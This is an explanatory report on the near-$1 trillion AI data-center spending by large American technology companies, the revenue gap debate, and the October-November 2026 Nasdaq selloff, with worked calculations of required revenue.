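# AI capital spending near $1 trillion and the revenue question behind the November 2026 stock selloff

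## What was spent and how share prices fell

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models and then run them for customers. The biggest builders are a few American companies that analysts call hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing. The usual list is Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026 on data centers and other long-lived assets, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Most of them spent more cash than their businesses brought in and raised the rest from lenders and investors.

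In the autumn of 2026 these companies' shares fell sharply, and their chip suppliers' shares fell further. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly every company listed on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record on October 6, had lost roughly 18 percent by November 20, and then recovered part of the loss. Investors had several reasons to sell, including a midterm election and rising interest rates, but they kept returning to the doubt that customers will ever pay enough for AI to cover what the companies are spending on it.

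### Cash, profit and the revenue gap

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. In a data center, these are the chips, the servers that hold them, the building, and the equipment that brings in power. The company pays its suppliers when it buys the assets, but the cost reduces its profits gradually. Accountants spread the price over the asset's useful life, which is the number of years the company expects to use it, and subtract part of the price from profit each year as depreciation.

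Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center in January and expects to use it for five years. Depreciation is then $200 million a year. Suppose also that its whole business brings in $700 million in cash that year, after wages, electricity and other running costs. Ignoring taxes, the company reports a profit of $500 million, because only a fifth of the data center's cost is deducted that year. But its free cash flow, which is cash from running the business minus capital spending, is minus $300 million. The company has to cover that shortfall from its savings or raise the money from lenders or new shareholders.

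The data center costs $200 million a year in depreciation and, say, $100 million in electricity and staff. The investors who put up the $1 billion also want a normal return, say 10 percent, which is another $100 million. The required revenue is therefore $400 million a year. AI revenue is what customers pay for AI models, for products built on them and for the computing that runs them. If they pay this company $250 million a year, the revenue gap is $150 million. The gap depends heavily on the data center's useful life. If the company has to replace everything after four years instead of five, depreciation rises to $250 million and the gap to $200 million, even if revenue stays the same.

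Profit and cash also differ in real accounts. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year and generated almost $183 billion in cash from operations, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The cash figure was higher partly because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. Reported profits alone don't show whether a company has cash left after capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had cash left, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, had negative free cash flow.

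### What the companies spent

| Company | 2025 spending (estimated) | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $120 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | – | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $115 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $68–76 billion | up to $145 billion |
| Four together | about $410 billion | up to about $740 billion |

Quiroz-Gutierrez collected the 2026 plans from the companies' earnings releases and calls at the end of October. The 2025 estimates for individual companies are calculated from the 2026 figures and the growth rates in 中财网's *AI烧钱难刹车 科技巨头2026资本支出或飙至8600亿美元* (2026), a short August item on a Chinese financial site. It gave rates of 83 percent for Amazon, 65 percent for Microsoft and 92 percent for Meta, but none for Alphabet. The combined $410 billion is a separate count by the technology site Tom's Hardware.

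These numbers are rougher than they look. In August, Microsoft seemed to be heading for about $190 billion, but by the end of October the figure was about $170 billion. Its fiscal year ends in June, so its spending may not cover the same twelve months as the other companies'. Capital spending also includes all long-lived assets, not just those used for AI. Amazon spends mainly on data centers and servers, but its total also includes warehouses.

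With those cautions, the published totals can be reconciled. The $740 billion total adds the four companies' plans, using the top of the range wherever a company gave one. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a nearly identical figure of $745 billion in July. The larger total of $828 billion also includes up to $88 billion for SpaceX. The "five tech giants" in that total are therefore not the same group as the five hyperscalers, which include Oracle instead of SpaceX.

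中财网 reported that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend close to $860 billion in 2026, up 80 percent. That growth rate implies about $480 billion in 2025, well above the four companies' $410 billion, so the forecast presumably covers at least one more company. According to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), a report in the Saudi business press, strategists at the bank Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American hyperscalers to raise their spending by more than half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, which implies a lower 2026 figure of under $800 billion. The same strategists thought the companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, that is less than required revenue, because breaking even leaves investors with no return.

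The phrase "$1 trillion" causes more trouble, because writers attach it to at least four different things:

- A running total. MPAK (2026), in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft и Meta инвестировали в ИИ уже 1,1 трлн долларов*, relays a Financial Times count of $1.1 trillion in AI capital spending by the four companies since 2023. The trillion in Morales's title is also a running total.
- Worldwide spending in 2026. البيان's *كيف يغير استثمار التريليون دولار معادلة الاقتصاد العالمي؟* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates, reported estimates that the world would spend just over $1 trillion on AI technologies during the year.
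- Technology companies' own spending on AI. The research firm Gartner put this at about $1 trillion and expected it to grow by 34.7 percent in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Расходы технологических компаний на ИИ уже превысили $1 трлн* (2026).
- A forecast for next year. Evercore and Bank of America both expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

AI capital spending in 2026 is near $1 trillion only if the count covers the whole world and includes more than the hyperscalers' data centers. For the big American builders alone, the defensible range is $740 billion to $860 billion, depending on which companies are counted. That is already close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defense in a year. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites the European Central Bank's November review of financial stability, which refers to forecasts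 of about $5.5 trillion in cumulative capital spending by America's biggest technology companies by 2030.

### The course of the selloff

The table gives closing levels for the Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Levels marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date (2026) | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 27,600 (record) | – |
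| October 14 | 26,692.87 | 7,718.94 |
| October 30 | – | about 7,580 |
| November 4 | about 25,740 | 7,688.62 |
| November 5 | 24,315.00 | 7,353.73 |
| November 13 | 25,136.27 | 7,561.67 |
| November 20 | about 22,600 | about 6,910–6,955 |
| December 4 | 24,187 | – |

The selling was well under way by mid-October, although people remember it as a November event. On October 14 the US government published a September inflation figure that was higher than investors had expected, and the Nasdaq fell 1.88 percent. Chip shares had already been falling for days. The iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund that tracks them, lost about 12.7 percent over eight straight trading days of declines, its longest losing run in 11 years, according to 龙 in *AI融资隐忧重压芯片股，全球科技板块本周已蒸发逾万亿美元*. By Thursday of that week, the world's 20 most valuable AI and chip stocks had together lost more than $1 trillion, by CNBC's count.

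Share prices fell sharply again on Friday, October 30, just after the big technology companies published their third-quarter results and spending plans. The Nasdaq closed down 2.9 percent and the S&P 500 down 1.8 percent, the worst day for both since June. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to the scale of the spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

On November 4, the day after the midterm election, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 1,569 points, the best day after a midterm in 44 years, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Amazon, Meta and Google were among the stocks that rose. Investors expected new limits on data centers, and reasoned that companies that could build less would keep more of their cash. Less building would also mean lower sales for their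 suppliers. Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent that day, and the power company Vistra fell 14 percent.

On November 5 the Nasdaq closed down 5.52 percent, the S&P 500 4.36 percent and the Dow 3.44 percent, according to Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026). It was the worst day for all three since April 2025. Suppliers lost the most. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell about 12 percent, the chipmaker AMD 17 percent, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, 9 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美股AI板块遭抛售* (2026), which cited Reuters. The same report put the Nasdaq nearly 12 percent below its October 6 record, which made the fall a correction, meaning a drop of 10 percent or more from a high. Early that afternoon, four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were still up, and makers of household staples had gained 1.5 percent.

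Asian markets followed overnight. On November 6, Japan's Nikkei 225 fell about 6 percent and South Korea's Kospi fell 6.02 percent, while American shares edged up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*. The following week was calmer, and by Friday, November 13, the Nasdaq had climbed back to 25,136, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

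The worst week was November 16 to 20, when the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 8.6 percent over the same days, which would put it at about 6,910. A price quote on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026) shows 6,954.60, which would make the fall closer to 8 percent. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that week, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but its shares fell 23 percent amid a crisis over its chief executive. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq the same week. On November 19 AI stocks "kept falling on worries their boom may be over", according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday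 11/19/2026* (2026).

On Monday, November 23, futures on American shares rebounded sharply, and Nvidia's price soared. Two days later, shares dropped steeply in the morning and then recovered most of the loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) still called it Wall Street's best week in more than a year. Technology shares fell again on December 4, leaving the Nasdaq at 24,187, according to Xinhua. That was about 12 percent below its record, about 7 percent above its November 20 level, and within 1 percent of its close a month earlier, on November 5.

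### How much value disappeared

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. A market can "lose" a trillion dollars without anyone handing over that sum, because when the last buyers of the day pay less than buyers did the day before, the lower price applies to every share. The size of a loss therefore depends on which shares are counted and over what period, and news reports often leave out both.

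Estimates of the market value lost on November 5 range from $2.5 trillion to $3.2 trillion, partly because they cover different groups of companies. Reuters, via 凤凰网, reported a loss of $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies. Other outlets gave the same figure for different groups. IBTimes UK's *AI Stocks Crash Worldwide* (2026) applied it to "global tech and AI stocks", and Times of Oman, citing CNN, applied it to the whole American stock market. Broader groups of companies give larger totals. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) reported a record $2.9 trillion for the S&P 500, and the Financial Times, via Hürriyet Daily News, reported $3.2 trillion for all American shares. Gioino's figure of roughly $3 trillion also covers American shares, but it dates from before the market closed.

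*Greatest loss of wealth in history raises AI doubts* (Patrick, 2026) puts the Nasdaq market's loss at $3.6 trillion, which it says is more than the value of the whole Australian stock exchange. This figure differs from the others, most likely because Patrick writes for an Australian outlet and is using Australian dollars. At 70 American cents to the Australian dollar, A$3.6 trillion is about US$2.5 trillion, which matches Reuters's figure. Croucher's figure of more than $4 trillion covers a different period, as it is what the Nasdaq's member companies lost in the whole week of November 16 to 20.

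The best estimates of the losses on November 5 alone are $3.2 trillion for the American market and $2.5 trillion for its largest technology companies. These figures suggest that about a hundred technology companies accounted for around three-quarters of the day's loss, though the fraction is approximate because the two counts come from different newsrooms. Nvidia lost about $448 billion that day and had lost nearly $1.4 trillion since its October record (Puri, 2026, *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*).

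The losses are bigger when measured from the October highs. *Números en rojo* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, put the S&P 500's loss from its record at about $8 trillion by November 20. At about the same time, Kalshi, which runs betting markets on future events, put the American stock market's loss at $7.5 trillion. The market can lose less than its largest companies, which make up the S&P 500, only if the others gain, so the two counts must have started or ended at different times.

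The largest reported loss, nearly $9 trillion for stock markets worldwide, comes from a November 21 headline by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026). The headline and its summary do not attribute the figure to a bank or data company, and they give neither a starting date nor a list of markets. The figure is probably one week's loss. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 335 points and its companies lost $2.9 trillion. At that rate, the index's 8.6 percent fall of November 16 to 20 comes to about $5.6 trillion, which leaves more than $3 trillion for all other markets. A longer period fits less well. If the S&P 500 alone had lost $8 trillion since October, a worldwide loss of $9 trillion over the same period would leave only $1 trillion for all other markets, which is hard to believe when the Kospi lost 7.95 percent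 in the third week of November alone. Because the source of the $9 trillion estimate is unknown, it is not reliable enough to support firm conclusions.

### Where the explanations part

People who accept these figures draw opposite conclusions from them. Some think AI revenue is too small for the spending and cannot grow fast enough to close the gap, so share prices had to fall. Others think the demand is real and investors panicked; the technology analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, called selling at that point "the wrong move". Croucher thinks investors were judging how companies finance AI and not AI itself, which could do well while many of its backers fail. The disagreement depends on how large AI revenue is, how much of the demand behind it the sellers themselves finance, how many years the chips will produce revenue, and whether lenders will keep lending until the revenue arrives.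 It also depends on how much of the selloff these issues caused, in a month that included an election, rising interest rates and a crisis at Nvidia.

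## The argument that AI revenue is too small for the spending

The pessimists mostly accept that AI works and that people pay for it, but they argue that companies are buying chips and buildings too fast for sales growth to repay the spending with a normal return. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, called this a "looming math problem" at the end of November 2026 (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). Zandi thinks AI revenue cannot keep paying for both new infrastructure and shareholders' returns. He said investors were right about the internet a quarter of a century ago, "but many still lost lots of money".

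Others had made the case earlier in the year. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, argued in March that AI is one of the largest capital-spending bubbles in history, comparable to railroads or fiber-optic cable, even if it transforms the economy. According to Metacast's podcast summary *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson had once agreed with Kedrosky but now had doubts, because businesses were adopting AI agents quickly and revenue was growing. CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* reported that worry about AI revenue being too small for the spending helped push the Nasdaq down nearly 3 percent in a week in June. The consultancy Bain & Company and the research firm Gartner published estimates of the shortfall in September and October, both in the trillions of dollars.

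Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management thinks growth in AI capital spending peaked in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026). He pointed to negative free cash flow at Meta, but expected a gradual slowdown rather than a crash.

### The "$600 billion question"

Most of these warnings use a calculation that David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, first made in September 2023. He estimated that customers would have to pay $200 billion for AI to justify the chips that Nvidia was selling. *AI's $600B Question*, his June 2024 update, raised the figure to $600 billion.

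Cahn doubles Nvidia's current annual rate of data-center chip sales because chips make up about half the cost of an AI data center, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubles that total to allow a 50 percent gross margin for the company that buys the computing and sells something made with it. The result is the amount end customers must pay over the life of one year's chips.

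| Date | Nvidia's yearly sales rate | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | about $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | about $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The sales rate for 2025 comes from a digest of Cahn's essays by Antoine Buteau, and the others come from dividing the last column by four. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) checked the latest figure by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, which also gives $1.5 trillion. Nvidia has grown since then. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion a year, and four times that is $1.85 trillion. This is a little too high, because Nvidia also sells chips for other purposes. But Cahn expects the method to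 increasingly understate the requirement, because it leaves out other companies' chips and the rising price of memory.

The 2024 essay also named a gap of $500 billion, using looser arithmetic. Cahn subtracted about $100 billion of assumed revenue in a single year from $600 billion that customers would pay over several years. That works only if spending has stayed at the same level for as long as the chips last, so that several years' purchases need repaying at once. By 2024, spending had not been at that level for that long.

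In the 2024 essay, Cahn predicted that overbuilding would hurt investors and help startups, which would get cheap computing, but Cahn never argued that AI would fail. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) still estimated revenue from end customers at only tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with trillions of dollars of investment over the next five years. By July 2026, Cahn thought that AI coding had made the path to repayment clearer.

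In the summer of 2024, Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs also asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" (quoted in Willison 2024). The investor Harris Kupperman later estimated that the data centers of 2025 would lose $40 billion a year to depreciation while bringing in $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Futurism's *Cloud Burn*. Kupperman's comparison is sounder than Cahn's gap because both figures cover one year, but it leaves out any return for investors.

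### Why a year's spending and a year's revenue don't compare

When planned spending for 2026 stood at $575 billion, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that hyperscalers were spending $12 on new capacity for every dollar they earned from AI. A landlord who buys a house for $300,000 and collects $25,000 in rent in the first year has the same ratio of spending to revenue. Whether the house was a good purchase depends on how many years the rent continues and what the landlord could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

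The ratio compares a single year's revenue and spending, so it can also make the position look worse or better than it is. Cahn estimates that a large data center takes about two years to build, so most of this year's revenue comes from equipment that companies bought earlier, when they were spending much less. But that revenue also has to cover the cost of all the older chips still in use, which the ratio leaves out.

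### What one campus has to earn

A fairer method turns the price of each asset into an equal yearly charge, in the way that banks set mortgage payments. If the owner collects the charge in every year of the asset's useful life, it repays the price and gives the chosen return on whatever part of the price is still outstanding. With *r* for the return and *n* for the useful life in years:

yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

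The formula comes from discounting. If an investor could earn *r* elsewhere, a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. Equal annual payments over *n* years are therefore worth the payment × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r today, and the owner earns a return of *r* when that value equals the cost. For $1 billion of equipment that lasts five years, a 10 percent return requires about $264 million a year. The earlier example gave $300 million because it added depreciation to a return on the full price. That figure is too high after the first year, because investors have by then recovered some of their money.

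Required revenue equals these charges plus running costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper by a Columbia economist for a Brookings conference in September, gives the costs of a real campus. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. A 1-gigawatt campus, five times the size, costs about $41 billion and draws as much electricity as roughly 850,000 American homes.

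The table is this report's calculation, not Van Nieuwerburgh's. It assumes that equipment makes up two-thirds of the $41 billion, the return is 10 percent, and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour.

| Item | Cost | Useful life | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $27.3 billion | 5 years | $7.2 billion |
| Buildings and power infrastructure | $13.7 billion | 20 years | $1.6 billion |
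| Electricity | – | – | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | – | $9.4 billion |

Running a 1,000-megawatt campus all year at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $613 million in electricity, a small share of the bill. Chips account for most of the bill, and the campus must earn back most of its cost before they wear out or newer ones replace them.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to spend $828 billion in 2026. That would buy about 20 such campuses and add about $190 billion to the revenue required each year. In Tunguz's ratio, spending of $575 billion is twelve times AI revenue, but the yearly revenue required to support that spending is about $130 billion, less than three times the AI revenue that the ratio implies.

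Each year's charge adds to those from earlier years. If the companies kept spending $828 billion a year, required revenue would reach about $950 billion after five years, more than the yearly spending.

The research institute Epoch AI used the same kind of formula for a typical 1-gigawatt data center and got $8.5 billion a year. Its model includes maintenance, staff, land, water and property tax, which suggests that these costs don't change the answer much.

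### Which assumptions are generous

Most of the simplifications in the example favor the companies. It assumes that the campus opens as soon as the owner pays for it and sells all its capacity from the first day. It leaves out staff, tax and research, which is expensive for any company that develops its own models. It also assumes that customers pay as much for a chip's work in its fifth year as in its first. Van Nieuwerburgh is doubtful about prices because today's shortage of computing supports them, and no one can tell from that shortage what customers will pay once the campuses now under construction open.

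A 10 percent return is modest when ten-year US government bonds yield nearly 5 percent, according to Croucher. Gartner's 12 percent return would raise the revenue the campus needs to about $10 billion a year. Equipment that lasted only three years would raise it to about $13 billion. Goldman Sachs lists chip life among the four assumptions that matter most to the size of the buildout. Running costs could matter even more. If they took half of all revenue, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, the campus would need nearly $18 billion a year, and the $828 billion of spending would require about $356 billion a year.

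The $190 billion requirement is too high in one respect, because the spending behind it also covers items other than AI, such as SpaceX's rockets and servers for ordinary cloud customers. If AI accounted for three-quarters of that spending, the requirement would fall to about $143 billion.

The price of a campus has little effect on the total revenue needed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated a price of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to the technology publication The Information. At that price, each campus needs more revenue, but the same budget buys fewer campuses, so the total stays just under $190 billion.

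The $190 billion is the yearly revenue the data-center owner must receive. When the owner rents computing to a company such as Anthropic, that company keeps part of what its customers pay. If half of that money reached the owner, customers would have to pay about $380 billion a year. Gartner expects at most 30 percent to reach the owner, which would raise the required customer spending to more than $630 billion. Adding the AI company's sales to the data center's rent would count the same money twice.

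### Why the published estimates are larger

An October version of Van Nieuwerburgh's model, described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), covers 188 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2032. Once fully operating, those campuses would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return. That is about $19 billion per gigawatt, twice the figure in the example above. Running costs explain most of the difference, since they take half of revenue in the model. The model also assumes nearly $9 trillion of investment, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, although it assumes the equipment lasts six years instead of five. If running costs took two-thirds of revenue, the requirement would rise to $5.38 trillion.

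Gartner estimates that data-center owners worldwide need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of 2030 but will get no more than $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). It expects AI capital spending to total $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030 and warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of that. Gartner analyst Will Sommer said revenue would be "insufficient to support profitable returns" on everything the companies plan to build.

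The 2030 deadline probably accounts for much of this gap. Equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will still be earning in 2032, but a count that stops in 2030 omits those later earnings. If spending rises steadily from about $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which fits Gartner's totals, the formula requires roughly $3.5 trillion to $4.5 trillion by the end of 2030 for a 12 percent return, depending on how quickly new data centers open. The low end is about what Gartner expects owners to receive. This doesn't refute Gartner, because staff and other running costs would widen the gap again. But a good part of the $4.9 trillion may be revenue that isn't needed until after 2030. Gartner thinks the 12 percent return could come at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

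Bain's estimate is the largest, at about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to support spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year (The National, *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031*, 2026). Bain had earlier projected $2 trillion a year by 2030, as the investment newsletter Anomaly Investments noted in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. Uses that Bain can already identify would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, and the other $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from robotics, autonomous systems and products that don't yet exist (McGeever, *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, 2026).

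The $6 trillion figure is four times $1.5 trillion, so Bain seems to assume that companies can afford to spend about a quarter of their revenue on capital projects. That is a stricter test than earning a normal return. By the formula, spending $1.5 trillion a year for five years would require about $1.7 trillion in annual revenue, or $3.2 trillion if running costs took half of it. Revenue from the uses Bain has identified would roughly cover the lower figure, but only if all of it reached the data centers.

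In a later calculation that goes beyond the one-year ratio, Tunguz has AI revenue growing from about $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years. That is 55 percent a year, within the range of the big cloud businesses' current growth. The calculation draws on estimates of about $5 trillion in capital spending through 2030, and applying the formula to that spending gives a similar result, $1.15 trillion. Of the published figures, Tunguz's later one is the closest to required revenue in the ordinary sense. It is also the least alarming, though few industries have kept up such growth from so large a base.

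### Objections to the arithmetic

The calculation counts only what customers pay for AI, but some companies profit from AI without selling it. Meta uses it to choose advertisements, and Amazon uses it to recommend goods. The objection is limited but valid, because extra advertising revenue can pay for chips just as subscription revenue can. It matters most for Meta, whose planned spending of $145 billion requires about $33 billion a year under the formula.

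Cahn's 2024 calculation already allowed for some of this. It credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion of new AI-related revenue each and six other companies with $5 billion each, and still found a large gap. Pessimists can also argue that only the increase in revenue counts, since Meta and Google sold targeted advertising long before the current boom. If both get better at it, part of what one gains comes from the other. The objection is also weaker for companies that mainly rent out computing, such as Oracle, because they depend on customers who pay for it.

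AI may also cut the companies' own costs, and these savings belong in the calculation because a dollar of wages saved is worth as much to shareholders as a dollar of sales. But a company can save no more than it now spends, and in the example above the savings would have to grow each year as new chips arrived. Savings at other businesses help only if those businesses pass some of them on by paying for AI. Bain's analysis allows for that, and *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports its conclusion that gains in business productivity won't cover the $6 trillion. Covello's more basic concern in 2024 was that AI was replacing low-wage work with something very costly, whereas earlier technologies had replaced expensive ways of working with cheap ones. That concern was based on 2024 prices, and it weakens if AI takes over well-paid work such as programming.

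A data center can be worth building even if it never earns a normal return, which is a harder objection for the pessimists to answer. If Microsoft stopped building and Google continued, Microsoft might lose existing cloud customers, so the profit it keeps by building counts as a benefit. Cahn has also described this arms race, in an essay that Buteau quotes: "If you don't acquire land, power and labor now, someone else will." Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent research in which competition for future profits leads companies to invest exceptionally large sums under great uncertainty.

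Defensive spending can be the right decision for each company and still lower the value of all of them. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google all spend enough to hold their positions, each keeps about the same customers but spends much more. Investors had presumably already counted on the profits from those customers.

People also told Cahn that AI chips are like railroads, where trains and towns follow once the tracks are built. Cahn largely agreed but answered that many railroad investors lost their money anyway, and that they had advantages owners of AI chips lack. A railroad has some power over its prices because only so many tracks can run between two cities, while customers can rent similar computing from many suppliers. The AI buildout is also larger relative to the economy. American railroad investment averaged about 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, according to a March draft by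 Van Nieuwerburgh. The September version put the AI buildout at about 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032. Railroad owners also never had to compete with new track that did far more work for a little more money. Cahn's 2024 example of such an improvement in chips was Nvidia's B100, with a promised 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25 percent more money.

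## The argument that demand is real and the selling went too far

Optimists argue that customers are buying AI computing about as fast as the cloud companies can install it, and that investors who sold in November sold good companies too cheaply. The best known optimist, Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., called the November 5 rout a "golden buying opportunity", according to Insider Monkey's *Dan Ives’ Top 5 AI Revolution Stock Picks* (2026). He compared the rout to the crash at the start of the Covid pandemic, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Tech-Crash wie zu Corona* (2026).

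Two weeks later, after a much worse week, Ives wrote of a "panic driven sell-off". Croucher reports that Ives blamed several causes, including the election, public opposition to data centers, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises, none of which involves a shortage of paying customers.

Optimists could also point to a recent recovery. The Nasdaq had fallen 10 percent from its June peak by July 29, then climbed to a record in October. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) quotes Mike Wilson, the chief US equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, who expected the "earnings and AI infrastructure story" to survive the summer's selling. Wilson was more guarded than Ives, saying the market was "no longer rewarding AI investment on faith alone".

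The Nasdaq was still slightly below its November 5 close on December 4, so Ives's timing has not been right so far. A month is too short to test a claim about years of AI profits, so the argument depends on the evidence about demand.

### Nvidia's sales

Optimists usually start with Nvidia's results. On November 17 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Net income rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion. The table uses the breakdown in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The growth rate for hyperscalers is calculated from the other rates.

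| Nvidia's customers or products | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | about 71% |
| AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Edge computing (chips used outside data centers) | $8.2 billion | 42% |
| Total | $115.8 billion | 103% |

These sales show that companies are spending money on AI, which nobody disputes. When Microsoft buys $1 billion of chips, Nvidia records the revenue whether or not Microsoft's customers pay for the computing. Pessimists cite the same sales, because in Cahn's calculation a record quarter for Nvidia makes the revenue shortfall bigger.

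Optimists reasonably reply that hyperscalers can see how busy their own chips are, and would be unlikely to raise their purchases by 71 percent in a year if the last batch were idle. They also argue that the boom no longer depends on a few giants, because purchases by everyone else nearly tripled. But that second group includes companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing and are also spending ahead of their revenue, and Nvidia has invested in some of its own customers. Purchases by businesses that use the chips themselves would be better evidence of demand, but the published breakdown doesn't separate them from the rental companies.

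Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue next quarter, excluding any sales of data-center computing to China. That would be 12 percent more than in the latest quarter, partly because next quarter is a week longer. If Nvidia sells evenly through the quarter, its weekly sales will rise only about 4 percent, after quarterly revenue rose 20 percent in the latest quarter. Nvidia clearly doesn't expect the slowdown to last, because it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the following fiscal year to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

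Nvidia has also backed that forecast with commitments to suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about 13 times what it cost to produce the last quarter's sales. A company that doubted its orders would be reckless to promise so much. The commitments are evidence of what Nvidia thinks its customers will buy, but the dispute is about whether those customers can earn the money back.

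### What the cloud companies earn

The cloud companies' results are better evidence, because their revenue comes from people who use the chips. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, so it already accounts for wear on the chips now in service. The increase in operating income is about $30 billion a year, which would be a 10 percent pre-tax return on $300 billion of new investment. Alphabet plans to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

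Microsoft's October earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, is also encouraging. Revenue at Azure, its cloud computing business, grew 48 percent. Operating income for the whole company rose 21 percent, slightly faster than total revenue.

The optimists' best argument comes from comparing these results with the required revenue calculated earlier, and it is much stronger than pointing to Nvidia. Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud businesses together brought in about $30 billion more in the third quarter than a year before, or $121 billion more at a yearly rate. By the earlier formula, the $375 billion that the two companies plan to spend in 2026 would require about $86 billion a year in revenue, or about $161 billion if running costs took half of revenue. The growth falls between those two figures. Neither the growth nor the spending is entirely from AI, and Microsoft's revenue figure includes Office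 subscriptions.

Some of the growth is less solid than it looks. Google has begun selling complete systems built around TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A TPU system is capital spending for the company that buys it, so this part of Google's revenue, like Nvidia's, depends on other companies' capital spending.

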